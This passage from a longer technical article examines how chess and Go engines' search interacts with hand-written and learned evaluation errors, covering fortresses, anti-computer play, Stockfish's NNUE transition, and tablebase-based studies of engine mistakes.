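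People soon learned to provoke such errors. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) republishes a 1983 article on how to save a lost endgame against the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer of the time. White can capture a cornered knight but then loses to Black's pawns, so White instead moves the king one square away from the knight. The computer's search finds that after the winning king march, White will come back and take the knight, so it gives up a pawn to delay the capture. Two moves later it gives up another, and the game is a draw. A search too shallow to reach the capture would have found no reason to sacrifice anything. Searching a little deeper therefore made the program's move worse in this position, a small case of amplification.

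Searching deeper reduces the horizon effect, because each extra half-move leaves fewer threats that extend beyond the search. When Friedel tried to recreate the experience for readers in 2020, a modern engine running in a web browser won another of the 1983 test positions even with a thousandth of a second per move. Berliner was right that deeper search can't remove the effect entirely, because some threat will always be longer than the search. But he also thought that programs of this design were near their limit, which soon proved wrong. *Computer Chess and Search* describes how Belle, a fast program with relatively little chess knowledge, won a world championship playoff against Chaos, which examined fewer moves more selectively.

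### When every leaf is wrong in the same way

Errors in evaluating fortresses are much harder to fix by searching deeper. In a fortress, the side with less material has a defence that the opponent can't break. A blocked position, where the pawns are locked together and the pieces have no way through, often works the same way.

Suppose White has two rooks where Black has two bishops or knights, an advantage of 4 points by the usual piece values. If neither side can make progress, the game is a draw, but every position the search reaches has the same material, so the formula scores them all at about +4. Minimax then returns about +4 whether it searches four half-moves ahead or forty. It can filter out an isolated error, but not one that affects every leaf it compares.

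A game from 2004 shows that extra search time can help very little. White had won two exchanges but had no clear way to open a line for the rooks. The engine Fritz 9 later put White 2.6 pawns ahead, and still did after fifteen minutes of analysis.

Such an error may do no harm for a long time. A program that wrongly scores its position as winning moves its pieces back and forth, and the game heads for a draw. The error becomes dangerous because of the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Once the search reaches this draw, the program correctly scores waiting as 0 and compares that with the score for breaking the position open. If a pawn push gives up a pawn, the formula may still score the result at +3, so the program pushes the pawn even if the push loses. A deeper search reaches the draw earlier in the game, but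 it rejects the pawn push only if it also reaches the point where the program starts losing more material.

### Nakamura against Rybka

In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura used this weakness to beat Rybka, then the top chess engine, in a game on the Internet Chess Club with three minutes per side. Copeland recounts in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* that Nakamura, playing Black, chose a poor opening and did not fight for space. Rybka pushed its pawns until they locked against his. Nakamura then gave up two rooks for minor pieces, which put the engine well ahead on material in a position where rooks were almost useless.

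As the fifty-move draw approached, Rybka pushed a pawn to avoid it. Copeland calls this a serious error and says Rybka later missed a chance to set up a fortress. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of the remaining pawns to bishops for show, and gave mate on move 271. Klein, who prints the position after move 174 with White still ahead on material, says Rybka was avoiding a draw by repetition, not one under the fifty-move rule. Under either rule, a false material advantage made a draw look like a loss of several points.

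The game is weaker evidence about deep search than its fame suggests, because three minutes for 271 moves allows only about two-thirds of a second per move. Copeland notes that Rybka was in severe time trouble when it missed the fortress. A slower game might have ended in a draw. But time trouble doesn't explain why the engine entered the blocked position or why it valued the rooks so highly. Copeland also remembers other games on the same site in which masters, including Nakamura, drew by closing the position, while the engine kept making the same strategic mistakes.

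Anti-computer play of this kind had a long history by then. Hsu reports that Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, performed at grandmaster level in tournaments but not in serious matches, where a human opponent had time to learn its weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly. In a 2002 match, world champion Vladimir Kramnik won two games against Deep Fritz with quiet play aimed at advantages that developed too slowly for the engine to detect. But the approach had limits, because a player still had to withstand the engine's strengths. Kramnik lost two later games, one through a blunder and one after a speculative sacrifice, and the match ended 4–4. Kasparov had chosen odd openings against Deep Blue in 1997 and complained afterwards that anti-computer chess was also anti-Kasparov chess.

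### Why Go has no hand-written rival

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has around 250 legal moves. Even with ideal move ordering, alpha-beta must evaluate 124,999 leaves to look four half-moves ahead, about 70 times as many as in the chess example with 30 moves per position.

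Faster computers could have made up some of that difference, but writing the evaluation was the greater difficulty. Counting pieces gives a rough estimate of who is winning in chess, but counting stones is of little use in Go. The winner depends on which groups of stones survive, and a fight dozens of moves long may decide that. A group can be beyond rescue well before the opponent captures it, and good players often leave it on the board rather than play out the capture. A formula has to recognise such groups by their shape and surroundings, and one mistake about a large group can make it favour the wrong player.

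The horizon effect is also severe in Go. In a pattern called a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board. Each time the defender adds a stone, the group survives for another turn and grows by one stone. A program that stops searching just after the defender's move scores the group as safe, so it keeps extending the group and may lose a dozen stones where it could have lost three. Quiescence search helps little, because a Go board often has several unsettled fights at once.

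Go programs became strong only after their developers replaced formulas with random play and later with neural networks. People later beat superhuman Go networks by capturing ring-shaped groups, but nobody could tell whether a formula would have had smaller faults, because no hand-written program was equally strong. Of the two games, only chess allows a fair comparison between hand-written and learned evaluations.

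### Are readable errors safer?

The main argument for hand-written evaluations is that people can trace an error to its source and fix it. Chess Programming Wiki describes the Stockfish Evaluation Guide, a 2017 web page where anyone can enter a position and see what each term contributes. *Chess From Code* includes extracts from another engine, Ethereal, with plain English comments beside the formulas. Readers can learn from one of these comments that the engine penalizes poorly supported pawns, without running an experiment.

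Hsu designed Deep Blue's chips with evaluation terms for every known weakness of chess computers, and with connections for external hardware in case new weaknesses appeared. Kasparov did not find a weakness large enough to win the 1997 match. This supports the method, but six games against one opponent can't rule out such a weakness.

When reading a formula, it is much easier to find a fault in an existing term than to identify a missing one. Klein recounts that Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the engine Shredder, asked a strong player why one of Shredder's moves was bad, and the player could only reply that "you just don't play like that". Berliner had the same difficulty with the advice not to open a file until you are ready to use it. People can state the rule in one sentence, but a program can't determine when it is ready from a simple count of pieces and squares.

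A new term can also interfere with existing ones. If a program already rewards mobility, a bonus for rooks on open files partly counts the same advantage twice, because such rooks usually have more moves. Chess Programming Wiki warns that such hidden dependencies can make an evaluation hard to maintain. Developers therefore have to test the whole program after each change. Stockfish's developers did this on fishtest, their system for playing versions of the engine against each other, according to documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

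Tests of that kind can leave a known fault in place. A fortress detector helps in a few positions but takes time in all of them, so it may lower the engine's overall rating. In *Are hybrid approaches stronger than pure nnue?* (Birchfield, 2021), an online discussion among chess programmers, one participant said Stockfish was nearly 90 Elo stronger than Crystal, a variant that handles fortresses better, when both used the classical evaluation. The participant gave no test conditions, and the two engines may have differed in other ways. Still, a developer who wants the highest rating has little reason to add a fortress detector, and an opponent who knows about the fault can aim for the few positions where it matters.

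Opponents also benefit from faults that are easy to understand. Nakamura did not need Rybka's code, because anyone who knew that the engine valued rooks highly in blocked positions could work out what to offer it. The fault is present in every blocked position, so a person can learn it from a few games and reproduce it without a computer.

A readable evaluation helps most between games, when developers have time to find a fault and can describe it easily. It doesn't protect the program during a game. Rybka's search could compare millions of positions, but it couldn't check the value assigned to a rook that appeared in all of them.

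## What happened when chess engines switched to learned evaluation?

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network evaluation and let users switch between it and the engine's hand-written formula. The alpha-beta search stayed the same, so this change is the closest thing in chess to a controlled comparison of hand-written and learned evaluation. In AlphaZero's 2017 match against Stockfish, the two engines differed in evaluation, search and hardware.

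### Why networks and alpha-beta seemed a poor match

People had been combining neural networks with alpha-beta search since the 1990s. Among the attempts Silver and colleagues list, NeuroChess won 13% of its games against GnuChess, Giraffe played about as well as an international master, and DeepChess reached the level of a strong grandmaster. None could compete with the best engines, whose hand-written evaluations were much faster. AlphaZero, which used Monte Carlo tree search, then beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

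Silver and colleagues suggested that part of this success came from averaging, which may let a network's errors cancel, whereas minimax would carry the largest error to the root. They did not test this explanation by running AlphaZero's network under alpha-beta. They found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, but that result compares two whole engines and does not isolate the effect of averaging.

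Speed could explain the earlier failures just as well. Stockfish searched about 875 times as many positions a second as AlphaZero. *Useful data*, a page of measurements by Stockfish's developers, shows how much such a slowdown would reduce search depth. Stockfish 9 needed 208 million positions to search the opening position to a depth of 30. With 1/800 as many, it reached a depth of only 13.

### A network that updates instead of starting again

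In 2018 Yu Nasu, a Japanese shogi programmer, designed NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), which was fast enough for alpha-beta search. Klein points out that it only had to evaluate positions better than a formula without slowing the search too much, and didn't need to match AlphaZero's network. NNUE spread through computer shogi before chess programmers took much notice.

*Chess AI* (2021) describes the version in Stockfish as a shallow network of four layers. Each of the network's inputs is a true-or-false statement about the squares of a king and one other piece, such as "White's king is on g1 and a white knight is on f3". With 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and ten kinds of piece, there are 40,960 such statements for each king, but no more than 30 can be true at once.

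For each true fact, the program adds a list of learned numbers to a set of running totals. If the knight moves from f3 to e5, the program subtracts the list for the knight on f3 and adds the list for the knight on e5. The lists for the other pieces stay in the totals, so two operations replace as many as 30. A king move changes every fact about that king, so the program has to rebuild those totals. After each update, it runs the totals through the small remaining layers to get a score.

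Stockfish's developers tested this shortcut by switching it off in a 2023 version. The engine slowed from 1.29 million to 0.70 million positions a second, which lowered its rating by about 68 Elo. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%. Even with the shortcut, NNUE typically runs at about half the speed of the formula, according to the Stockfish help page *Syzygy tablebases*.

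The first networks learned from millions of positions that Stockfish had scored by searching to a moderate depth with its hand-written formula. *Chess AI* therefore calls the network a "search depth multiplier". Suppose the formula scores a position as level, but a search finds that White wins a pawn a few moves later. The training score is about +1. A network that learns to recognise such positions can score them at +1 without searching, and the engine's search can look further ahead from there.

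This kind of training removes only the errors that a moderate search can correct. In a fortress, the formula overrates every position the search reaches, so the training score is also too high. The first NNUE networks were learned evaluations, but their training scores came from searches that used a hand-written formula, so they could reproduce its persistent mistakes.

### The launch tests

Stockfish's announcement of the change gives the results of two large matches between the network and the formula. In the first, each side had ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, on one processor thread. In the second, each side had double both times and used eight threads.

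| | 10 + 0.1 seconds, one thread | 20 + 0.2 seconds, eight threads |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Network wins | 24,193 (40.3%) | 12,756 (31.9%) |
| Draws | 27,264 (45.4%) | 24,567 (61.4%) |
| Network losses | 8,543 (14.2%) | 2,677 (6.7%) |
| Elo gain | 92.8 ± 2.1 | 89.5 ± 2.0 |
| Wins per loss | 2.8 | 4.8 |

The second match used about sixteen times as much processor time, but the useful increase was smaller because parallel threads duplicate some work. The network's Elo lead barely changed, but its wins per loss rose by two-thirds.

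Elo and the ratio of wins to losses differ here because only Elo counts draws. Elo depends on the average score, with a draw worth half a point, and the network scored 63.0% in the first match and 62.6% in the second. With more time, both sides made fewer losing mistakes and more games ended in draws, which pulls any score towards 50%. If the extra time had turned wins and losses into draws at the same rate, the network's lead would have dropped to about 65 Elo. It stayed near 90 because the network's losses fell much faster than its wins.

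Stockfish's developers recommend comparing engines with another measure, which depends less on the choice of openings. It uses pairs of games in which the engines play the same opening once with each colour. By this measure, the network led by 61 points in the first launch match and 83 in the second.

If deeper alpha-beta search had magnified the network's errors more than the formula's, the network should have lost ground in the second match. It gained ground on two of the three measures and held steady on the third. But an engine with a hand-written evaluation can also keep its lead when both sides have more time. *Useful data* compares older versions of Stockfish, all with hand-written evaluations. With six times as much time per game, version 8's lead over version 7 went from 96 to 100 Elo, and version 10's lead over version 9 went from 71 to 66.

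These matches were fair to the hand-written evaluation. Next Chess Move's *Add NNUE evaluation*, which reproduces the developers' notes on the change, includes two further tests of the new program, with its network switched off, against the previous version. The results imply that the new program was weaker by about 3 Elo in short games and 1 Elo in longer ones. The developers had also spent years tuning the search to suit the hand-written evaluation, so any mismatch between search and evaluation probably hurt the network.

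Outside tests gave mixed results. *SPCC*, a series of engine tests, reported that a July 2020 build with NNUE won 357 games against Stockfish 11, drew 597 and lost 46. That is a lead of about 112 Elo, though some of it may have come from other improvements since Stockfish 11. Chess.com ran a 600-game tournament between Stockfish with NNUE, Stockfish 11 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reported that the three performed almost equally, with Leela finishing three points above an even score and Stockfish 11 three points below.

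Draws may account for much of that disagreement. If 90% of games end in draws, an engine that wins all the others still scores only 55%, a lead of 35 Elo. Fast games with many decisive results reveal a difference in strength more clearly, but they don't show how much that difference matters in slow games on powerful hardware.

### Equal time is not equal search

The launch matches gave both evaluations the same time, so the network had to win while examining fewer positions. MMarco measured search depths in a July 2020 test, *SFNNue test, 3m + 1s*, with three minutes per side plus a second per move. An early NNUE version searched to an average depth of 26.5, compared with 28.0 for Stockfish 11.

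A match with the same number of positions per move would probably have shown a larger advantage for the network. Slowing the 2023 version by 46% lowered its rating by 68 Elo, and NNUE had a similar speed disadvantage at launch. Adding 68 to the launch result of about 90 suggests an advantage of roughly 160 Elo at equal numbers of positions. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different versions of Stockfish and different sets of openings.

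Neither kind of match provides much evidence about rare failures. Suppose the network misjudged one unusual type of position so badly that it lost one extra game in a thousand, and that it would otherwise have averaged a 63% score in those games. Its overall score would drop by 0.06 percentage points, or about half an Elo point, which is well within the launch test's margin of error. But an opponent that knew how to reach that type of position could win repeatedly. The launch matches were between two versions of Stockfish, each choosing the moves it scored highest, and neither was trying to reach positions the other misjudged.

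Some evidence suggests that the network also improved defence. *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*, an article on the 2020 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, describes its author's practice matches between the two evaluations. The author was surprised that the network defended even better than the formula, because defence had not been a particular strength of self-taught engines. This is an expert's impression of ordinary games, and a deliberate search for bad positions might have given a different result.

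### What became of the averaging argument

NNUE's success shows that a learned evaluation can work without averaging. Stockfish backs up the network's scores by minimax, as it did with the hand-written formula's scores, and it became much stronger after the switch. Before 2018, alpha-beta programs with networks had lost to those with hand-written evaluations. This reversed once Nasu made the networks fast enough.

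Minimax can still carry a large error to the root, and the result shows only that such errors did not outweigh the benefit of better scores. As shown earlier, an opponent's replies filter out many isolated overestimates, and searching one move deeper often corrects them. NNUE may also make fewer large errors than a deep network would, because it is much smaller and its early training scores came from searches that had already resolved many exchanges.

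*Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* compares Leela with Stockfish 13, which differ greatly in their networks as well as in their search. A more direct test would run one network under both kinds of search with the same number of positions. Leela played at above 2200 Elo with one position per move and at about 3000 with 100. Its strength rose faster than Stockfish's as both searched more, but barely increased above 10,000 positions per move. Leela's network also supplies move probabilities that steer its search, so averaging can't explain all of the early gains.

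Tournament results from the time don't settle the matter either. In October 2020 Stockfish with NNUE beat Leela in the championship final by 18 wins to 9, with 73 draws. Stockfish had also won the previous final with its hand-written evaluation.

### Three years with two evaluations

The formula stayed in use after the network's launch on 6 August 2020. Another change that day limited the network to positions where the two sides had fairly equal material. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020) gives speed as the reason. When one side is a queen ahead, both evaluations will usually identify the winner, and the formula does it faster. This hybrid gained about 18 Elo over the pure network in short games and 11 in longer ones. As in the launch matches, the longer games showed a smaller Elo gain but more wins per loss, 1.6 compared with 1.4.

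Mixing two evaluations in one search can create errors that neither makes alone. Suppose two moves are equally good, but the network scores the position after the first at +0.8 and the formula scores the position after the second at +1.1, because the formula tends to give higher scores. The engine will choose the second move only because of this difference in scale. A deeper search would compare more such pairs and favor positions scored by the formula. A week after the launch, the developers rescaled the network's scores to match the formula's more closely. The change gained between one and five Elo points in tests (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20200814-1439*, 2020).

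Developers later found other uses for the formula. The 2021 discussion that Birchfield started lists endings with a bishop against pawns, some possible fortresses, and Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions. One engine author said networks had trouble learning when to scale an advantage down. For example, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board can't beat a bare king that reaches the corner where the pawn would promote, if the bishop can't attack that corner. The game is a draw even though the attacker is 4 points ahead in material. A programmer can write a rule that multiplies the advantage by zero, but a network has to learn the exception from examples.

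A participant in the same discussion warned that the hybrid's rule for lopsided positions would apply the formula to fortresses, which often involve a large material advantage, and that the formula was likely to overrate them. Another participant doubted that perfect fortress detection would add much Elo.

In August 2023 Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written formula altogether. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* gives their reasons. The formula made up about a quarter of the engine's code, and it had not supplied the useful ideas for the network or the search that they had hoped for. By then the engine used it only in positions where a material advantage had almost decided the game. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered the engine's rating by between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo, and the developers expected the loss to shrink further with more thinking time.

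### How much of the later gain came from the network?

According to Stockfish's help page, the hand-written formula was about 250 Elo weaker than the network when the developers removed it. The gap had been 90 Elo when the network was launched. It grew partly because the networks improved and partly because the developers changed the search to suit the network.

Within months of the switch, Stockfish played worse with its hand-written evaluation than it had before. Uski (2020), in *Stockfish classical going downhill now*, reported that the then-current version with its network off was about 20 Elo weaker over 6,440 games than the last version before NNUE. Another participant explained that a more accurate evaluation lets the engine discard unpromising moves with less checking. The hand-written evaluation had to run with the same aggressive pruning, which sometimes discarded moves that the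 engine needed to examine.

The size of the search tree supports this explanation. To search the opening position to depth 30, the last version before NNUE examined 40.6 million positions, and Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, examined 41.4 million. Stockfish 17 needed only 6.3 million. These counts come from a single position, and search depth does not mean exactly the same thing in every version, but the drop shows how far the search had moved from the one developers tuned for the formula.

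Comparisons between releases have the same problem. In games with five seconds per side, Stockfish 12 was between 174 and 217 Elo stronger than Stockfish 11, depending on the openings. According to the release notes, the gain came from both the network and tuning of the whole engine. The launch matches are therefore a better guide to the effect of the new evaluation alone, even though the first network was weaker than later ones.

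### Using search to correct the network

Stockfish now adjusts its evaluation during a game. Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history* describes the first version, which Stockfish's developers borrowed from another engine, Caissa. The program keeps a table with an entry for each arrangement of pawns. After it searches a position, it compares the result with the network's original score and records the difference. When it evaluates another position with the same pawn arrangement, it uses that entry to adjust the new score.

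For example, suppose the network gives a position +0.60, but a search below it returns +0.40. The program lowers the table entry for that pawn structure. It might then score a similar position at +0.57 instead of +0.60, and further results in the same direction would lower it again. Deeper searches change the table more. The program ignores cases where a strong capture cut the search short, and it limits the total adjustment to a small fraction of a pawn.

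Correction history targets errors that many positions share, which minimax alone can't cancel. But the search must first find some evidence of the error. If the network overrates every position in a line by the same amount, the search returns the same inflated value as the static evaluation, and the program learns no correction. Once some lines reach a draw by repetition or the fifty-move rule, the search can return a lower value, and the program can apply the resulting correction to other positions with the same pawns.

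The first version gained only one or two Elo. In September 2024 the developers added tables for other groups of pieces, such as the placement of kings, rooks and queens. The results in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240917-1901* (2024) correspond to gains of about 4 Elo in short games and 9 in longer ones. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the developers stop such tests once the evidence for a gain is strong enough, and a lucky run can end a test early.

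In December 2025 the developers let all threads on the same part of a machine share one set of corrections. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042* (2025), a thread can then use corrections that another has already learned for a pawn structure. The change made no clear difference with one thread, but it gained about 2 to 4 Elo with eight threads, 5 with 64 and 11 with 256. A larger search therefore produced more useful corrections, at least when the threads could share them. The extra search improved the scores that the engine used to choose its moves instead of amplifying their errors.

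According to Stockfish's release notes for version 18, correction history and other search changes made the engine significantly better at evaluating fortresses and detecting stalemates. The notes give no separate figures for either. Correction history suits fortresses because their pawns rarely move, so one table entry can apply to thousands of positions. But version 18 also had a new network, and the overall gain of up to 46 Elo over version 17 doesn't show how many fortresses the engine still misjudges.

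### Which errors can the newer networks inherit?

After removing the formula, Stockfish's developers still wanted a quick way to evaluate one-sided positions, so Stockfish 16.1 used a second, smaller network for them. Version 19, released in September 2026, went back to a single network. According to the release notes, this made the engine stronger in positions where the small network had done badly. The small network was learned, but like the formula, it had saved time in most positions and introduced errors in some.

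Developers also still choose some of the network's inputs. Version 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and version 19 removed redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. These changes make some facts easier for the network to use, but training still determines how much each one counts, so developers can no longer look up the value of a threatened knight as they could in a formula.

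The largest change in training was which engine scored the positions. Starting with Stockfish 14 in 2021, the Leela project supplied billions of training positions, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. For version 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions and had a strong Leela network rescore all of them. Stockfish's network no longer learns mainly from searches that use the old hand-written formula, so it should be less likely to repeat the formula's mistakes, though it may repeat Leela's. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) notes that what makes good training data for these networks was poorly understood and documented.

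Leela's evaluation has also improved. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that treats each square of the board as a separate item. It learns which squares are relevant to each other in a given position, so it can connect a rook with a target at the far end of an open file. In Leela, this design added more than 100 Elo and led to tournament victories over Stockfish.

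Leela still averages values in a Monte Carlo tree search, and Stockfish still uses alpha-beta. Learned evaluation has made engines with both kinds of search much stronger, and better networks have continued to improve them. But because Leela's networks now score Stockfish's training positions, the two engines may share some evaluation errors that a match between them might not reveal.

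## Does search correct a learned evaluation where perfect play is known?

In simple chess endgames, researchers can count an engine's mistakes directly instead of inferring them from its matches, because computers have already worked out the result of every position.

### Counting mistakes with an endgame tablebase

An endgame tablebase is a database that gives the true result of every position with a particular set of pieces. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Endgame Tablebases*, programs build one by exhaustive retrograde analysis, working backwards from the end of the game. The program first marks every checkmate as a loss for the player to move. Any position with a move to one of these losses is a win, and any position where every move gives the opponent a win is a loss. The program repeats these two steps until it finds no new wins or losses, then marks the remaining positions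 as draws, without ever estimating a value. Tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

*On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021), a University of Alberta thesis, used tablebases to check the moves of Leela Chess Zero. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) published the main results in a conference paper with the same title. Leela chose one move in each position, and the move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The test left out lost positions and those where every move has the same result. A move that kept the win counted as correct even if it delayed the win, so an engine could pass while shuffling its pieces until the fifty-move rule ended the game. Haque and colleagues left open how often this would happen.

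### What more search did for Leela

Haque tested Leela's network alone and with searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. A simulation is one pass through the search tree. Without search, Leela played the move with the highest probability in the network's policy output. The table gives mistakes per million positions, calculated from Haque's results. The last row covers about 831,000 positions, a random 1% sample of one five-piece endgame.

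| Endgame | Network alone | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 1,496 | 18 | 12 | 3 |
| Queen against rook | 2,539 | 29 | 11 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 104 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,412 | 89 | 27 | 11 |
| Pawn against queen | 1,419 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Pawn against rook | 2,398 | 36 | 13 | 5 |
| All six four-piece endgames | 2,306 | 35 | 12 | 4 |
| Queen and rook against queen | 18,573 | 857 | 516 | 278 |

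In the four-piece endgames, 1,600 simulations cut mistakes from 47,581 to 89 across 20.6 million positions. In the three-piece endgames, the network alone made five mistakes in about 54,000 positions, and 400 simulations removed them all. Search helped less in the five-piece endgame, where 1,600 simulations reduced mistakes by a factor of 67, compared with 535 for four pieces.

The accuracy of search also depended on the quality of the network. Haque repeated the four-piece test with an early version of Leela's network, which made mistakes in 10% of positions without search. The same 1,600 simulations reduced this by a factor of only 26, to 0.39%, which was still higher than the strong network's rate without search.

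Without search, the strong network made mistakes more often in positions whose distance from checkmate was uncommon. This may be because few such positions occurred in its training, but Haque did not count them. Search corrected most mistakes in positions where the result was only a few moves away. In queen against rook, all the mistakes that remained after 400 simulations were in positions far from mate.

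### How search spoiled a correct move

In 19 of the four-piece positions, the network alone chose correctly but all three searches chose wrongly. All but two of these positions had one pawn on each side. In the example that Haque analyses most closely, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White can win by pushing the pawn to d4, but moving the king to b3 only draws. The search goes wrong as follows:

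1. The policy output gives the pawn push a probability of 35.6% and the king move 34.8%, so the network alone plays the winning move.
2. The value output scores the position at 0.146 after the king move and 0.105 after the pawn push. Both look close to a draw, but the wrong move looks slightly better.
3. The search gives more weight to this value gap than to the policy's preference. Under the selection formula given earlier, with c = 1 and 50 visits to each move, the policy's preference adds only 0.0016 to the pawn push, while the value gap is 0.04.
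4. Searching a little further doesn't help, because the network also scores the next positions after the pawn push close to zero. Both pawns promote, and White then gives three checks. The last one attacks the Black king with the Black queen behind it, so White wins the queen. The network scores that position above 0.99, but it is 15 half-moves from the start.
5. The search begins to see these wins after about 2,200 simulations, and the average value of the pawn push jumps. From about 2,700 simulations, Leela plays the winning move.

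The policy's influence fades as visits accumulate, so in a long search the value output determines the move, even if that output is wrong throughout the searched part of the tree.

In one five-piece position, Leela chose a winning move with up to 36 simulations, a drawing move at every budget from 37 to 80,187, and a winning move again above that. This is amplification, because a larger search budget turned a won game into a draw. Testing only budgets between 37 and 80,187 would not have revealed that a smaller search did better.

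### Mistakes removed, left and created

Haque's counts give a rough idea of how often each outcome occurs at 1,600 simulations.

| | Four pieces | Five-piece sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the network alone | 47,581 | about 15,430 |
| Removed by search | at least 47,511 | at least 15,200 |
| Left by search | at most 70 | about 200 at most |
| Created by search | at least 19 | at least 27 |

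The counts of errors that search created are minimums because Haque lists only the positions where all three searches failed. Search may also have misplayed some positions at 1,600 simulations that it had played correctly at 400.

Search removed far more mistakes than it created, but those it created made up at least a fifth of the 89 that remained in the four-piece endgames. Search introduced a mistake in about one in 1.1 million of the four-piece positions that the network alone had played correctly, compared with one in 30,000 in the five-piece sample. This rate was 36 times higher in the five-piece sample, while the network's own error rate was only eight times higher. Haque chose the five-piece endgame partly because it is difficult, so these figures can't predict how often search would introduce mistakes in a full game of chess.

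Most of the other mistakes at 1,600 simulations were network mistakes that search had not yet corrected. In one position with a pawn against a rook, the network valued a king move that draws at 0.91 and the best-rated winning move at 0.85. Search needed about 12,000 simulations to switch to the winning move.

### Stockfish on the same kind of test

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (2023), Sadmine, Husna and Müller of the Alberta group extended the test to Stockfish 15.1, which used NNUE, and compared it with a newer version of Leela on 17 endgames. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawing ones, while Leela's rates were 1.32% and 1.07%. Stockfish did better in the three-piece endgames and most of the five-piece ones, and Leela did better in most of the four-piece ones.

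When White had a queen and rook against a pawn, Stockfish misplayed winning positions more often if White could capture the pawn at once, which a beginner would probably do. The capture was available in 87% of the winning positions that Stockfish misplayed, compared with 57.5% of those it played correctly.

Sadmine and colleagues then let both engines search 400 positions before each move, using four test sets where their error rates had differed by a statistically significant amount. Both made far fewer mistakes, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish. A small alpha-beta search can therefore also correct many of a learned evaluation's mistakes. The result is little evidence about deep search, because the study tested only one search size and Stockfish normally examines 400 positions in well under a thousandth of a second. The study also did not count how often search replaced a correct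 move with a mistake.

Other details of the set-up make the error rates hard to interpret. Stockfish's network gives a score but no move probabilities, so the moves it chose without search were not directly comparable with Leela's. Sadmine and colleagues also set both engines to a rating of 2850. If they used Stockfish's strength limiter, which makes the engine play some weaker moves, part of Stockfish's error rate came from that setting. Leela made mistakes in 0.96% of queen-against-queen positions in their test, compared with 0.15% in Haque's.

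### When the policy is right and the value is wrong

As the spoiled positions show, one network can choose the right move and still misjudge the position. This can happen because AlphaZero's training fits the policy to the search's visit counts and the value to game results, without requiring the two to agree. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) measured this disagreement in small games with known solutions in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*.

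In tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero soon learned to play perfectly with search, but its value output was badly wrong in about 4% of all positions, often scoring a win as a loss or the reverse. In some of these positions, the policy still picked the winning move. The value errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never reached. Grupen and colleagues argue that search hides these errors because a program that plays well seldom enters the positions it misjudges.

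To find more positions with large value errors, researchers made AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself using the moves its search ranked lowest. In Connect Four, this turned up more than 50,000 different endgame positions with such errors. They then changed the training so that it sometimes chose moves by value alone and added rotated or mirrored positions where the network's scores disagreed most. This reduced the average error in the endgame positions by 45%.

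### Solved games where many mistakes remain

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) found many more mistakes after search. They trained small AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and Chomp, then checked the programs' moves with exact solvers. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

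On square Chomp boards, AlphaZero found every winning move in the games that Kong and colleagues recorded. The simple winning strategy there is to leave one row and one column of equal length, then copy the opponent's moves. Rectangular boards have no such simple strategy. With 800 simulations per move, AlphaZero chose a best move 61% of the time on a 9 × 10 board and 47% on a 10 × 11 board, and its first move was wrong in every game. In Connect Four it chose a best move 79% of the time, but it made at least one mistake in each of its 60 games.

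Kong and colleagues then added the solver's best moves to the training, without changing the search. The program played all 60 games on the 10 × 11 board perfectly, although it chose correctly in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions. The improvement shows that much of the problem lay in what the network had learned. The training data may partly explain these learned errors. In AlphaZero's Connect Four games, the player to move went on to win from 14% of the positions that the solver scored as lost, because the opponent made a mistake. The value output then learned from those misleading results.

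These error rates can't be compared directly with Haque's. The Connect Four solver ranks quicker wins higher, so a slower win counted as a mistake. Training was also short, at about 14,000 games for Connect Four, compared with 7.5 million in Grupen and colleagues' work. Kong and colleagues tested only one search budget, so their results don't show whether more search would have removed the remaining mistakes.

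More search helped KataGo, a much stronger program, only slightly in Go endgames. Husna and Müller (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested this leading open-source Go program on endgame puzzles that an exact solver can solve because they divide into independent parts. A talk on the work, *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, reports small and inconsistent gains as the search grew from 100 to more than 100,000 positions. From 120 starting positions where White could win by half a point, the solver won every game as White, while KataGo, searching 100 positions per move, won 109.

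In one puzzle, KataGo searched 200,000 positions without finding the only winning move. It switched between three losing moves and estimated its chance of winning at 30–34%, when the true figure was 100%. The narrow winning margin probably explains much of the difference from chess, where a small advantage often leads to a new queen or a captured piece, which the network easily recognises.

### A hand-written evaluation on the same positions

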